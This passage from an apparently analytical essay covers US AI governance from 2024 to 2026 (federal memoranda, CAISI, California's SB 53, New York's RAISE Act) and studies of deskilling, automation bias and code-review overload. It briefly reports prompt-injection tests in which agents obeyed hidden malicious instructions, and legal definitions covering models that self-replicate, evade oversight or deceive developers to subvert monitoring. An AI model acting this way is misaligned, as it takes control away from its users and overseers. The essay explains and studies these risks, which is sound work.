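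The U.S. AI Safety Institute could not compel a company to hand over a model. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It then worked with its British counterpart to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The Claude tests also covered how well the model's safeguards worked. None of the tests directly examined whether a model would evade oversight.

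Even so, this was a real change from DARPA's explainable AI programme, in which researchers had tried to help users understand individual answers. The institute's staff were trying to find out what a model could do before anyone used it, which they could attempt without understanding how the model worked.

In July 2024, NIST also published a generative AI companion to its framework, as the order had required. The companion listed twelve risks, one of which covered automation bias and over-reliance on AI. It did not list loss of control as a separate risk.

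### What M-24-10 asked of the benefits office

A December 2020 law gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 270 days to issue guidance on the federal government's own use of AI, but OMB took more than three years. In March 2024 its director, Shalanda Young, set requirements for agencies in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), usually known as M-24-10.

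The memorandum's strictest requirements applied to two categories of AI. "Safety-impacting" AI could significantly affect things such as human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. "Rights-impacting" AI served as a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights, opportunities or access to services. Young listed uses that agencies had to presume were in one category or the other, including controlling power grids, moving vehicles, diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who is eligible for government benefits.

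The memorandum would therefore have covered a tool that drafts benefit decisions at the Social Security Administration. The agency could argue that it did not, because the clerk's own judgment was the principal basis for each decision and the draft only helped her. That argument would be false in practice if she approved drafts without opening the attachments, even though her name was on every file. Only the agency's chief AI officer could overturn the presumption, and the officer had to write a risk assessment and report to OMB to do so.

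Before using a covered system, an agency had to assess its likely effects, test it in realistic conditions, and have someone outside the development team review the results. It then had to monitor the system and repeat the testing at least once a year. If the risks remained unacceptable, the agency had to stop using the system as soon as practicable.

The memorandum's main requirements for the people working with AI were these:

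- **Training.** Staff operating a system needed periodic training specific to that product. It had to help them interpret the output and counter problems such as automation bias.
- **Human oversight.** Each agency had to identify decisions in which the AI could not act without additional human oversight and accountability. If nobody could intervene immediately, the system needed a fail-safe to minimise the risk of significant harm.
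- **Appeals.** Where practicable, people harmed by rights-impacting AI had to have access to a person who could reconsider the result.
- **Opting out.** Where practicable, people could choose a human alternative to the AI. Agencies did not have to offer this when they used the AI solely to detect fraud or investigate crimes.

On paper, this is the period's most complete response to the passive kind of loss of control. It named automation bias, which Executive Order 13960 had not. But it measured oversight mostly by what agencies set up, and a clerk could complete her training and still have too many files to review each one carefully. Young did not set a minimum review time per file or tell agencies to test reviewers by adding known errors to the queue.

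She also did not tell agencies to keep their staff in practice. The appeals and opt-outs might have done this indirectly, since an agency that must offer a human decision needs someone who can make one. A few clerks would have kept deciding cases by hand, much as Bainbridge's plant operators might run the process manually for part of each shift. How much practice they got would have depended on how many applicants knew about these options and used them.

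The memorandum required less on explanation. An agency had to notify people when AI led to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits, and tell them about any right to appeal. The memorandum referred agencies to their existing duties to explain the reasons for such decisions.

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI. They could ask OMB for a single extension of up to a year. A chief AI officer could waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that the requirement would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it annually and normally publish a summary.

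Publication was a useful check, but the officers who policed AI use in their agencies were also responsible for promoting it. Intelligence agencies did not have to follow these practices, and the memorandum did not cover AI in national security systems at all. Agencies' published lists for 2024 contained more than 1,700 uses of AI, and agencies initially put 227 in the two categories. OMB had given some of them extra time, so compliance at the December deadline does not show how well the requirements worked.

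### A roadmap and no statute

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law that would create an independent body to license advanced models. The Senate's leadership moved more slowly. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed forums with company executives, researchers and advocates, including one on "doomsday scenarios", and released a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024.

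The senators wrote in the roadmap that an opaque system may be unacceptable where existing law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. This was the roadmap's clearest statement on understanding, and it is essentially the rule already in place for credit.

The senators' roadmap was much less definite about loss of control. The senators asked committees to define artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks) and to assess its likelihood and dangers. They also wanted a framework for deciding when the government should require tests before a model's release. The roadmap did not propose a licence or a kill switch, and its most concrete figure was at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence. Supporters could reasonably say that senators should understand a technology before regulating it. Critics objected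 that the Senate had already spent a year learning about the problem and was now asking its committees for more study.

Congress enacted no later statute on loss of control outside military matters. In July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bipartisan bill to give the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis, but Congress adjourned in January 2025 without enacting it.

### In force on 19 January 2025

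On Biden's last full day in office, these were the main federal civilian measures on explaining, overseeing or testing AI:

| Measure | Who had to follow it | What it required | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders | Specific reasons for refusing credit | Congress |
| Executive Order 13960 | Civilian agencies | AI that people could understand and switch off | The president |
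| Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act | Developers above 10^26 operations and owners of the largest clusters | Reports, including results of any relevant safety tests | The president |
| M-24-10 | Federal agencies, except for intelligence and national security uses | Testing, training, human oversight, fail-safes and appeals | OMB |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody | Nothing, though it recommended a way to deactivate AI | NIST |
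| AI Safety Institute agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic, by choice | Access to major new models for testing | The institute or the company |

None of these measures let a federal official order a company to correct or shut down a model that had escaped the company's control. The government could learn that a model had copied itself in a test if the company had run the test and the model was large enough to be covered.

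Biden had created most of these rules without new legislation, so Trump was able to revoke Executive Order 14110 without Congress on 20 January 2025. That April, OMB replaced M-24-10 with a new memorandum, M-25-21.

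## The 2025 reversal in Washington and the states' response

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking President Biden's Executive Order 14110, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with that aim, as far as the law allowed. The order gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and the advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

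Developers gained the most from the 2025 reversal because they no longer had to report their largest training runs or the results of any tests for self-replication. The reversal also removed the definition that listed evading human control as a mark of a dangerous model.

Much of the earlier federal policy survived. Trump's 2020 order still required civilian agencies to keep a way to deactivate AI that did not work as intended. Lenders still had to give reasons for refusing credit. NIST's voluntary framework and the government's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in place. Because the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance, the administration could rewrite M-24-10 but still had to have a memorandum in place.

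### New rules for the benefits office

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the replacement on 3 April 2025 as *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually known as M-25-21. He told agencies to "cut down on bureaucratic bottlenecks" and to treat governance as a way to make innovation possible. The requirements are in an appendix, and they changed less than this language suggests.

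| Provision | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered by the strictest rules | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | One category, "high-impact" AI |
| Exempting a use presumed to be covered | Only the chief AI officer, after a risk assessment, with a report to OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate" official, in writing to the chief AI officer; OMB receives the finding on request |
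| Operator training | Periodic and specific to the system, including automation bias | Periodic and specific to the system; no mention of automation bias |
| Human oversight | Agency identifies decisions the AI may not take without additional oversight | Oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Fail-safe | Required where nobody can intervene immediately | Required "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" |
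| Telling people about an adverse AI decision, and letting them opt out | Required for rights-impacting AI, with exceptions | Not among the minimum practices |
| Human review after deployment | At least once a year, with new tests | Periodic, "where feasible" |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer, on stated grounds, with a report to OMB and a public summary | The same |
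| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

A tool that drafts benefit decisions would normally be high-impact, since the category includes AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions about access to critical government services. Vought specified that a use can qualify whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot exempt the tool just by pointing to the clerk who approves each draft. But he also noted that AI used in a high-impact process does not qualify if its output is not a principal basis for the agency's decision. So the agency could still argue, as it could under M-24-10, that the clerk's judgment is the basis, and it no longer has to send that argument to OMB unless OMB asks.

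The missing reference to automation bias may matter little in a well-run agency, because operators must still learn to manage the risks of the system they use. The end of the opt-out matters more, because under M-24-10 applicants who asked for a human decision would have given a few clerks practice in deciding cases. Vought retained human review and appeals "when appropriate", so clerks may still get some practice, but only on cases that have already gone wrong.

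He also made one improvement, requiring the person who accepts the risk of a high-impact system to sign its impact assessment. Weizenbaum had complained that nobody was responsible for the output of the Pentagon's computers, and a signature at least gives an investigator someone to question.

Vought's supporters can fairly say that agencies are more likely to follow a shorter list. But M-24-10's deadline had already passed when he replaced it, and he gave agencies another year to document their compliance while their use of AI was growing quickly. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted 1,110 AI uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282.

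### What agencies did by the deadline

In April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied with the federal deadline for AI risk management (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, some of which help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

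The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Those decisions may well be correct, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision. But reclassifying a tool removes every minimum practice, while a waiver removes only the requirements it names, and an agency has to justify it every year. This difference probably helps explain why FedScoop found almost no waivers.

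The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had neither posted updated inventories nor answered the reporters. Homeland Security's AI uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph someone and search for a biometric match. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, noted that Vought had kept many of the earlier requirements, so agencies could have been preparing since March 2024.

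All of this comes from agencies' own reports. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration checked the documentation for five high-impact systems that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was using to help select its workload. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), two had no documented impact assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance. Staff said they had checked data quality for all five systems, but only one had testing documents. IRS managers said that as of July 2026 the Treasury had not told them how to implement the memorandum.

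The IRS agreed to complete the assessments by November 2026. Under Vought's rules it should have stopped using any noncompliant system in April. A missing assessment makes it hard for anyone outside the team to find out whether a system works badly.

GAO found a more basic problem at the same agency, the loss of staff who worked on AI. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says* (2026) describes a GAO audit that ended in March 2026, after deep staff cuts at the IRS. The agency's research division had lost 63 people who worked on AI full-time or part-time. The chief technology officer's office had lost half of its AI team and had paused or suspended its support for 10 of 11 AI uses. GAO warned that the IRS might deploy AI "without resources to ensure they are used responsibly". One official said the agency might shelve a model that flags tax returns for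 audit because it might no longer have the staff to carry out the audits.

Unlike in the benefits office example, the IRS did not cut those people because a tool had replaced them. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would help make up for the losses. If it does, the IRS will depend more on AI while employing fewer people who can tell whether it works. M-25-21 requires suitable oversight for each high-impact use but sets no minimum number of people to provide it.

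### A smaller institute and a research agenda

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test models and make voluntary agreements with companies, but it would concentrate on weaknesses in foreign AI systems and on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The listed risks did not include loss of control. CAISI would also argue abroad against regulations that burden American companies.

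Some of CAISI's work still bears on control. In September 2025 it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, partly by hiding malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing a task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on leading American models. When an agent follows such instructions, its user loses control of it to a third party. Testers can measure how often this happens without understanding the model's internal workings.

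CAISI remained small. Congress allowed it roughly $10 million for 2026, about the same as it allowed the institute in 2024, and its staff probably number in the dozens. Britain's equivalent receives about £66 million a year. Like the institute, CAISI could not compel a company to hand over a model.

The administration gave it more to do in July, when Trump's advisers finished the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan is more candid about how little people understand AI than anything in Biden's order. Its section on interpretability opens by acknowledging that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes AI systems hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence or other settings where lives are at stake.

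The advisers presented this as an obstacle to using AI, much as DARPA had nine years earlier. They proposed research on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability would help people understand models. Control here means keeping a system within limits even if nobody can be sure of its goals, for example by monitoring its actions or restricting its access. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep working properly when someone tries to mislead it. The plan recommended that DARPA start a programme on all three with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), that the next national research strategy give them priority, and that agencies and universities hold a hackathon to look for weaknesses in AI systems.

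*Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the section and described it as central to the plan. But the section's recommendations had no budget or deadline. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan pointed out that the plan relied heavily on the NSF while the administration was "gutting" it. The White House had asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of that cut in January 2026, which protected the researchers but did not create the programme. By October 2026 there was little public sign of new federal money dedicated to the three subjects.

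The rest of the plan, however, promotes faster adoption. The advisers considered slow adoption the main obstacle to getting value from AI and wanted a "try-first" culture across American industry. But Narayanan and Kapoor's best reason for optimism was that slow adoption gives people time to develop controls. A government can sensibly fund research and encourage adoption at the same time, but in this case adoption was already ahead of the research.

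### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department runs the national laboratories, which have large computers and long experience of classified work on nuclear weapons. Developers would have to take part and, if the department asked, provide code, training data and model weights. Anyone who deployed a covered model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

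Under the bill, a loss-of-control scenario includes an AI system that disobeys its instructions, breaks or alters its operating rules, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues goals its designers did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator set a limit of 200. The definition would be far too broad to trigger fines, but that is less of a problem in this bill, where it mainly sets out which scenarios the Energy Department should look for and assess the likelihood of.

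The bill would require developers to submit to testing, but it sets no score that a model must reach before release. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress within about a year. The options could go as far as nationalising the most advanced AI.

Supporters want the government to see evidence that companies now choose whether to collect and share. Critics can answer that giving the government a copy of a model's weights creates another copy that a spy could steal, and that slow testing could delay harmless products. The bill's threshold also has the same weakness as Biden's threshold. The senators' bill went to the Commerce Committee and had not become law by October 2026.

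### The states write reporting duties

On the day the senators introduced their bill, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

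The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

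SB 53 does not define "loss of control". Legislators avoided much of the difficulty of defining it by limiting the rule to cases involving an injury, which a company can recognise without deciding what control means. As a result, the rule excludes most events that might serve as warnings. The loss-of-control clause would not apply if an agent deleted a customer's database or broke into another company's computers and nobody was hurt.

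The deception clause could catch a problem before anyone is hurt, but only if the developer notices that its model deceived it and judges that the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The possible causes include a model evading its developer's or user's control. The dollar figure is close to the one Stix and colleagues use to distinguish between deviation and bounded loss of control.

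Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their approach to catastrophic risk and explain how they manage the danger that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. They must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, which rules that apply only when a product goes on sale do not cover. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

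New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Their version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the text much closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois legislators took up frontier model regulation in SB 315.

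The California and New York laws require companies to report incidents, whereas Biden's order asked for the results of tests that companies chose to run. The laws are also binding, unlike CAISI's agreements. But they deal almost entirely with active loss of control and misuse. Neither law helps the clerk with eighty files, and neither lets a state official order a company to shut down a model that has escaped its control.

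### One national rule

The administration had already tried to stop the states. In the spring of 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In its July action plan the White House told agencies to limit how much AI funding went to states whose rules might make the money less effective, but said it would not interfere with "prudent laws". Another attempt at a moratorium, in the annual defence bill, failed in December.

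Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He began the order by recalling that he had revoked his "predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". A leaked draft had criticised California for basing regulation on speculation about catastrophe, but the signed version instead singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

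An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and states with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider whether federal rules could override state ones. He asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety and the states' own use of AI. Under that law, a state could still require its benefits office to keep experienced clerks.

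A legal challenge to SB 53 looks difficult to win. One argument is that a state may not excessively burden commerce between states, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. Companies might do better with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make them publish opinions. A requirement to report confidentially that a model has injured someone seems easier to defend than a requirement to publish views on catastrophic risk. The state laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

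The policy argument for a single rule is better than the legal one. A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so the strictest large state in effect sets the rule for people in the other 49, who never voted for its legislators. When a company discovers an incident, different states' reporting forms and deadlines get in the way of working out what happened. Unlike a state emergency office, the federal government also has the intelligence agencies, national laboratories and classified information needed to judge some of the gravest risks.

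When Trump signed the order, no federal statute required a developer to report a loss of control, so opponents of preemption argue that removing the state duties would have left only developers' promises. They also argue that the compliance burden is smaller than supporters of preemption imply when they warn of fifty sets of rules. SB 53 and the RAISE Act overlap heavily, and their main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, which can afford to comply with both. States can also correct a bad law sooner than Congress usually does, and what California learns from its first reports could improve a federal law.

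A single federal rule on incident reporting would be better than several state rules, provided it required at least as much. The timing of preemption is crucial because if Congress preempts the state rules before it creates a federal reporting duty, the government may learn of an incident only when a company chooses to disclose it or a victim complains. Doing both in the same law would give companies a single report to file and ensure that the government learns of every incident. Several 2026 bills contain preemption clauses, but they differ on whether the federal duty would take effect at the same time.

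## Studies of how people who use AI keep or lose skill and judgment

Rules on human oversight and incident reporting achieve little unless someone can recognise a wrong or deceptive output. The argument's second premise is that people lose this ability as they hand work over to AI. Researchers have begun to test that premise, mostly on doctors, programmers and students rather than benefits clerks.

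### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines video of the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the same video and marks anything suspicious. Hospitals judge doctors partly by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, because finding more of them lowers patients' later risk of cancer.

The best-known study of deskilling appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI detection software, and counted only colonoscopies done without it. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so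 the real effect could be slight or very large.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it. The review also explains that one such study cannot settle the matter because it did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the season, a change in the mix of patients or some other trend could account for part of the fall. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site.

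*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had the AI software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

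| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. After they lost it, they were not clearly better or worse than when they started.

This result is weaker evidence against deskilling than it first appears. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The trial also measured something slightly different, because doctors judge a polyp's size by eye and not every polyp is an adenoma.

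The two studies may also both be right. The Polish doctors examined some patients without the software during months when they were still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade after doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors had lost a habit of close attention more than a skill. This would reassure a hospital that plans to stop using the software, but not one whose software might fail without warning, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, would be working without software they still regularly used.

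Other results are more favourable to AI. Okumura and colleagues, whose three-year study Pedersen's team discusses, found that doctors' unaided detection rates held steady after the software arrived, although the ordinary experience doctors gained over those years could have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors trained with the software performed better in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

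### Learning with help

The Polish doctors had learned their job before they started using the software. Bainbridge worried more about the next generation of operators, who would supervise a process they had never run.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a small version of this problem through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half, chosen at random, had access to a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

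The programmers who had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The effect, about 0.74 standard deviations, is fairly large for such experiments. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them more.

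Using AI did not save a statistically significant amount of time on average either, though everyone with AI finished the second program and four of the 26 people without it did not.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to find and fix their mistakes averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Two who let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, the more curious ones may have learned more with any approach. The quiz also came immediately after the task, so it did not measure long-term retention. The trial is good evidence that people can finish a job with AI without learning how the result works, but it did not test whether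 experienced programmers lose what they already know.

Longer and larger trials, mostly with students, have found both positive and negative effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews them according to how well each design can establish a cause. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students, some were given a mathematics tutor based on GPT-4. The tutor improved their scores on practice problems by 48%, but on a later exam without AI they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. In a trial by Barcaui with 120 participants, those who had studied with a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

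Contractor and Reyes found instead that, among 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a supervised test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had used it to produce text lost their advantage once they no longer had the assistant. In trials with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues similarly found that the harm from AI use fell mainly on people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

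Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skill across a population. The trials that test people without AI are small, and the companies with records of millions of conversations do not test their users. That seems right, so the second premise holds only in a conditional form, which is that people learn less when they let AI do the part of the work that would have taught them something. A benefits office creates this condition when it gives a new clerk finished AI-written drafts from her first day.

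### Accepting a wrong answer

An experienced clerk may be able to spot a wrongful denial and still approve it. Researchers test for this tendency, called automation bias, by putting errors into an AI system's advice and counting how many people follow the wrong advice.

In 2025, Qazi and colleagues tried this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could use or ignore advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors' diagnostic accuracy averaged about 73%, against about 85% for the others. Because every doctor had received the training, the trial cannot show whether it helped, but it was clearly not enough to protect them from the errors. Real AI advice is probably wrong in far fewer than half of cases, which would reduce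 the total harm but might also make each error harder to notice.

The bias can get worse when rejecting a suggestion takes slightly more effort than accepting it. Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a labelling task. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. The benefits office could easily create the same incentive by letting the clerk approve a draft with one click but requiring a written justification for any change.

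These experiments use questions that have right answers, but people also ask AI what they should value and how they should act. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that this was undermining users' judgment. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Two of the researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

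The researchers had AI models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They mostly rated the potential for harm, because the transcripts rarely showed what the user did next. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer. When the researchers included moderate cases, the rate reached about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but stayed below 1% in software development.

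They found direct signs of actual harm in fewer conversations. In 0.048%, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and that they later regretted. These figures are probably underestimates, since most people would not come back to tell Claude they regretted what they did.

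The classifications are also rough. Sharma and colleagues report that the model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. Because they analysed conversations one at a time, they could not observe whether anyone's judgment got worse over months of use. They also point out that losing a skill need not disempower anyone, as when people who have GPS forget how to navigate by the stars. But the clerk is losing the skill she needs to tell whether a denial is correct.

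For most users, then, the study gives little reason for alarm. Its most troubling result is that, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. This weakens the objection that people will abandon a system that serves them badly.

### More code than people can read

The argument's fourth premise is that AI produces more output than people can review. Software companies are a good place to test this because they record who wrote and who checked each change to a program. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague normally reviews it before the company merges it into the product.

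He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged requests within a year by using AI. The company gave them records of 802 developers and 196,212 requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the average number of requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this rise may have had other causes, and the researchers' main estimate of AI's effect, after allowing for company-wide changes, is an increase of about 1.5 times.

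If the company had kept the same number of review hours per developer and had people review every request, each request would have received 1/2.09, or about 48%, of the earlier review time.

The company did not do this. The total number of requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. Humans reviewed 68% of requests, down from 89%, and AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. These figures imply that the number of requests no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

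The share of requests on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if each reviewer had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and approved nearly all of the extra code without it.

Quality did not suffer by the usual measures. The share of requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat. Reverts, which are requests that undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of the total. If the thinner review had let through much more obviously broken code, developers would have had to undo much more of it, so the decline in reverts is evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

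But a revert happens only after someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. The revert rate does not count flaws that nobody has found or that make the program harder to change next year. Rapid growth can also hide a problem, because new requests enter the total immediately, while some of the reverts they need come later. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and how easy the code is to maintain. The argument about control concerns how many developers still understand the product, which the revert rate does not measure either.

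One study found evidence that people do not simply approve AI's work without scrutiny. It compared requests to merge code that were similar in size and made by the same developer in the same month. Requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of requests, so reviewers may have examined AI's code as carefully as people's but still had too much of it to review.

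This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and others may adopt them more slowly. Evidence from public code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of requests to change code that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors cause it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", whose work shows heavy automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work was therefore already getting less review than most before agents were in use.

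*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most code-change requests written jointly by a person and an AI tool were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code had theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members of the project did. One would hope for the reverse, since these contributors are the least likely to know what their changes might break.

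### What a reviewer adds

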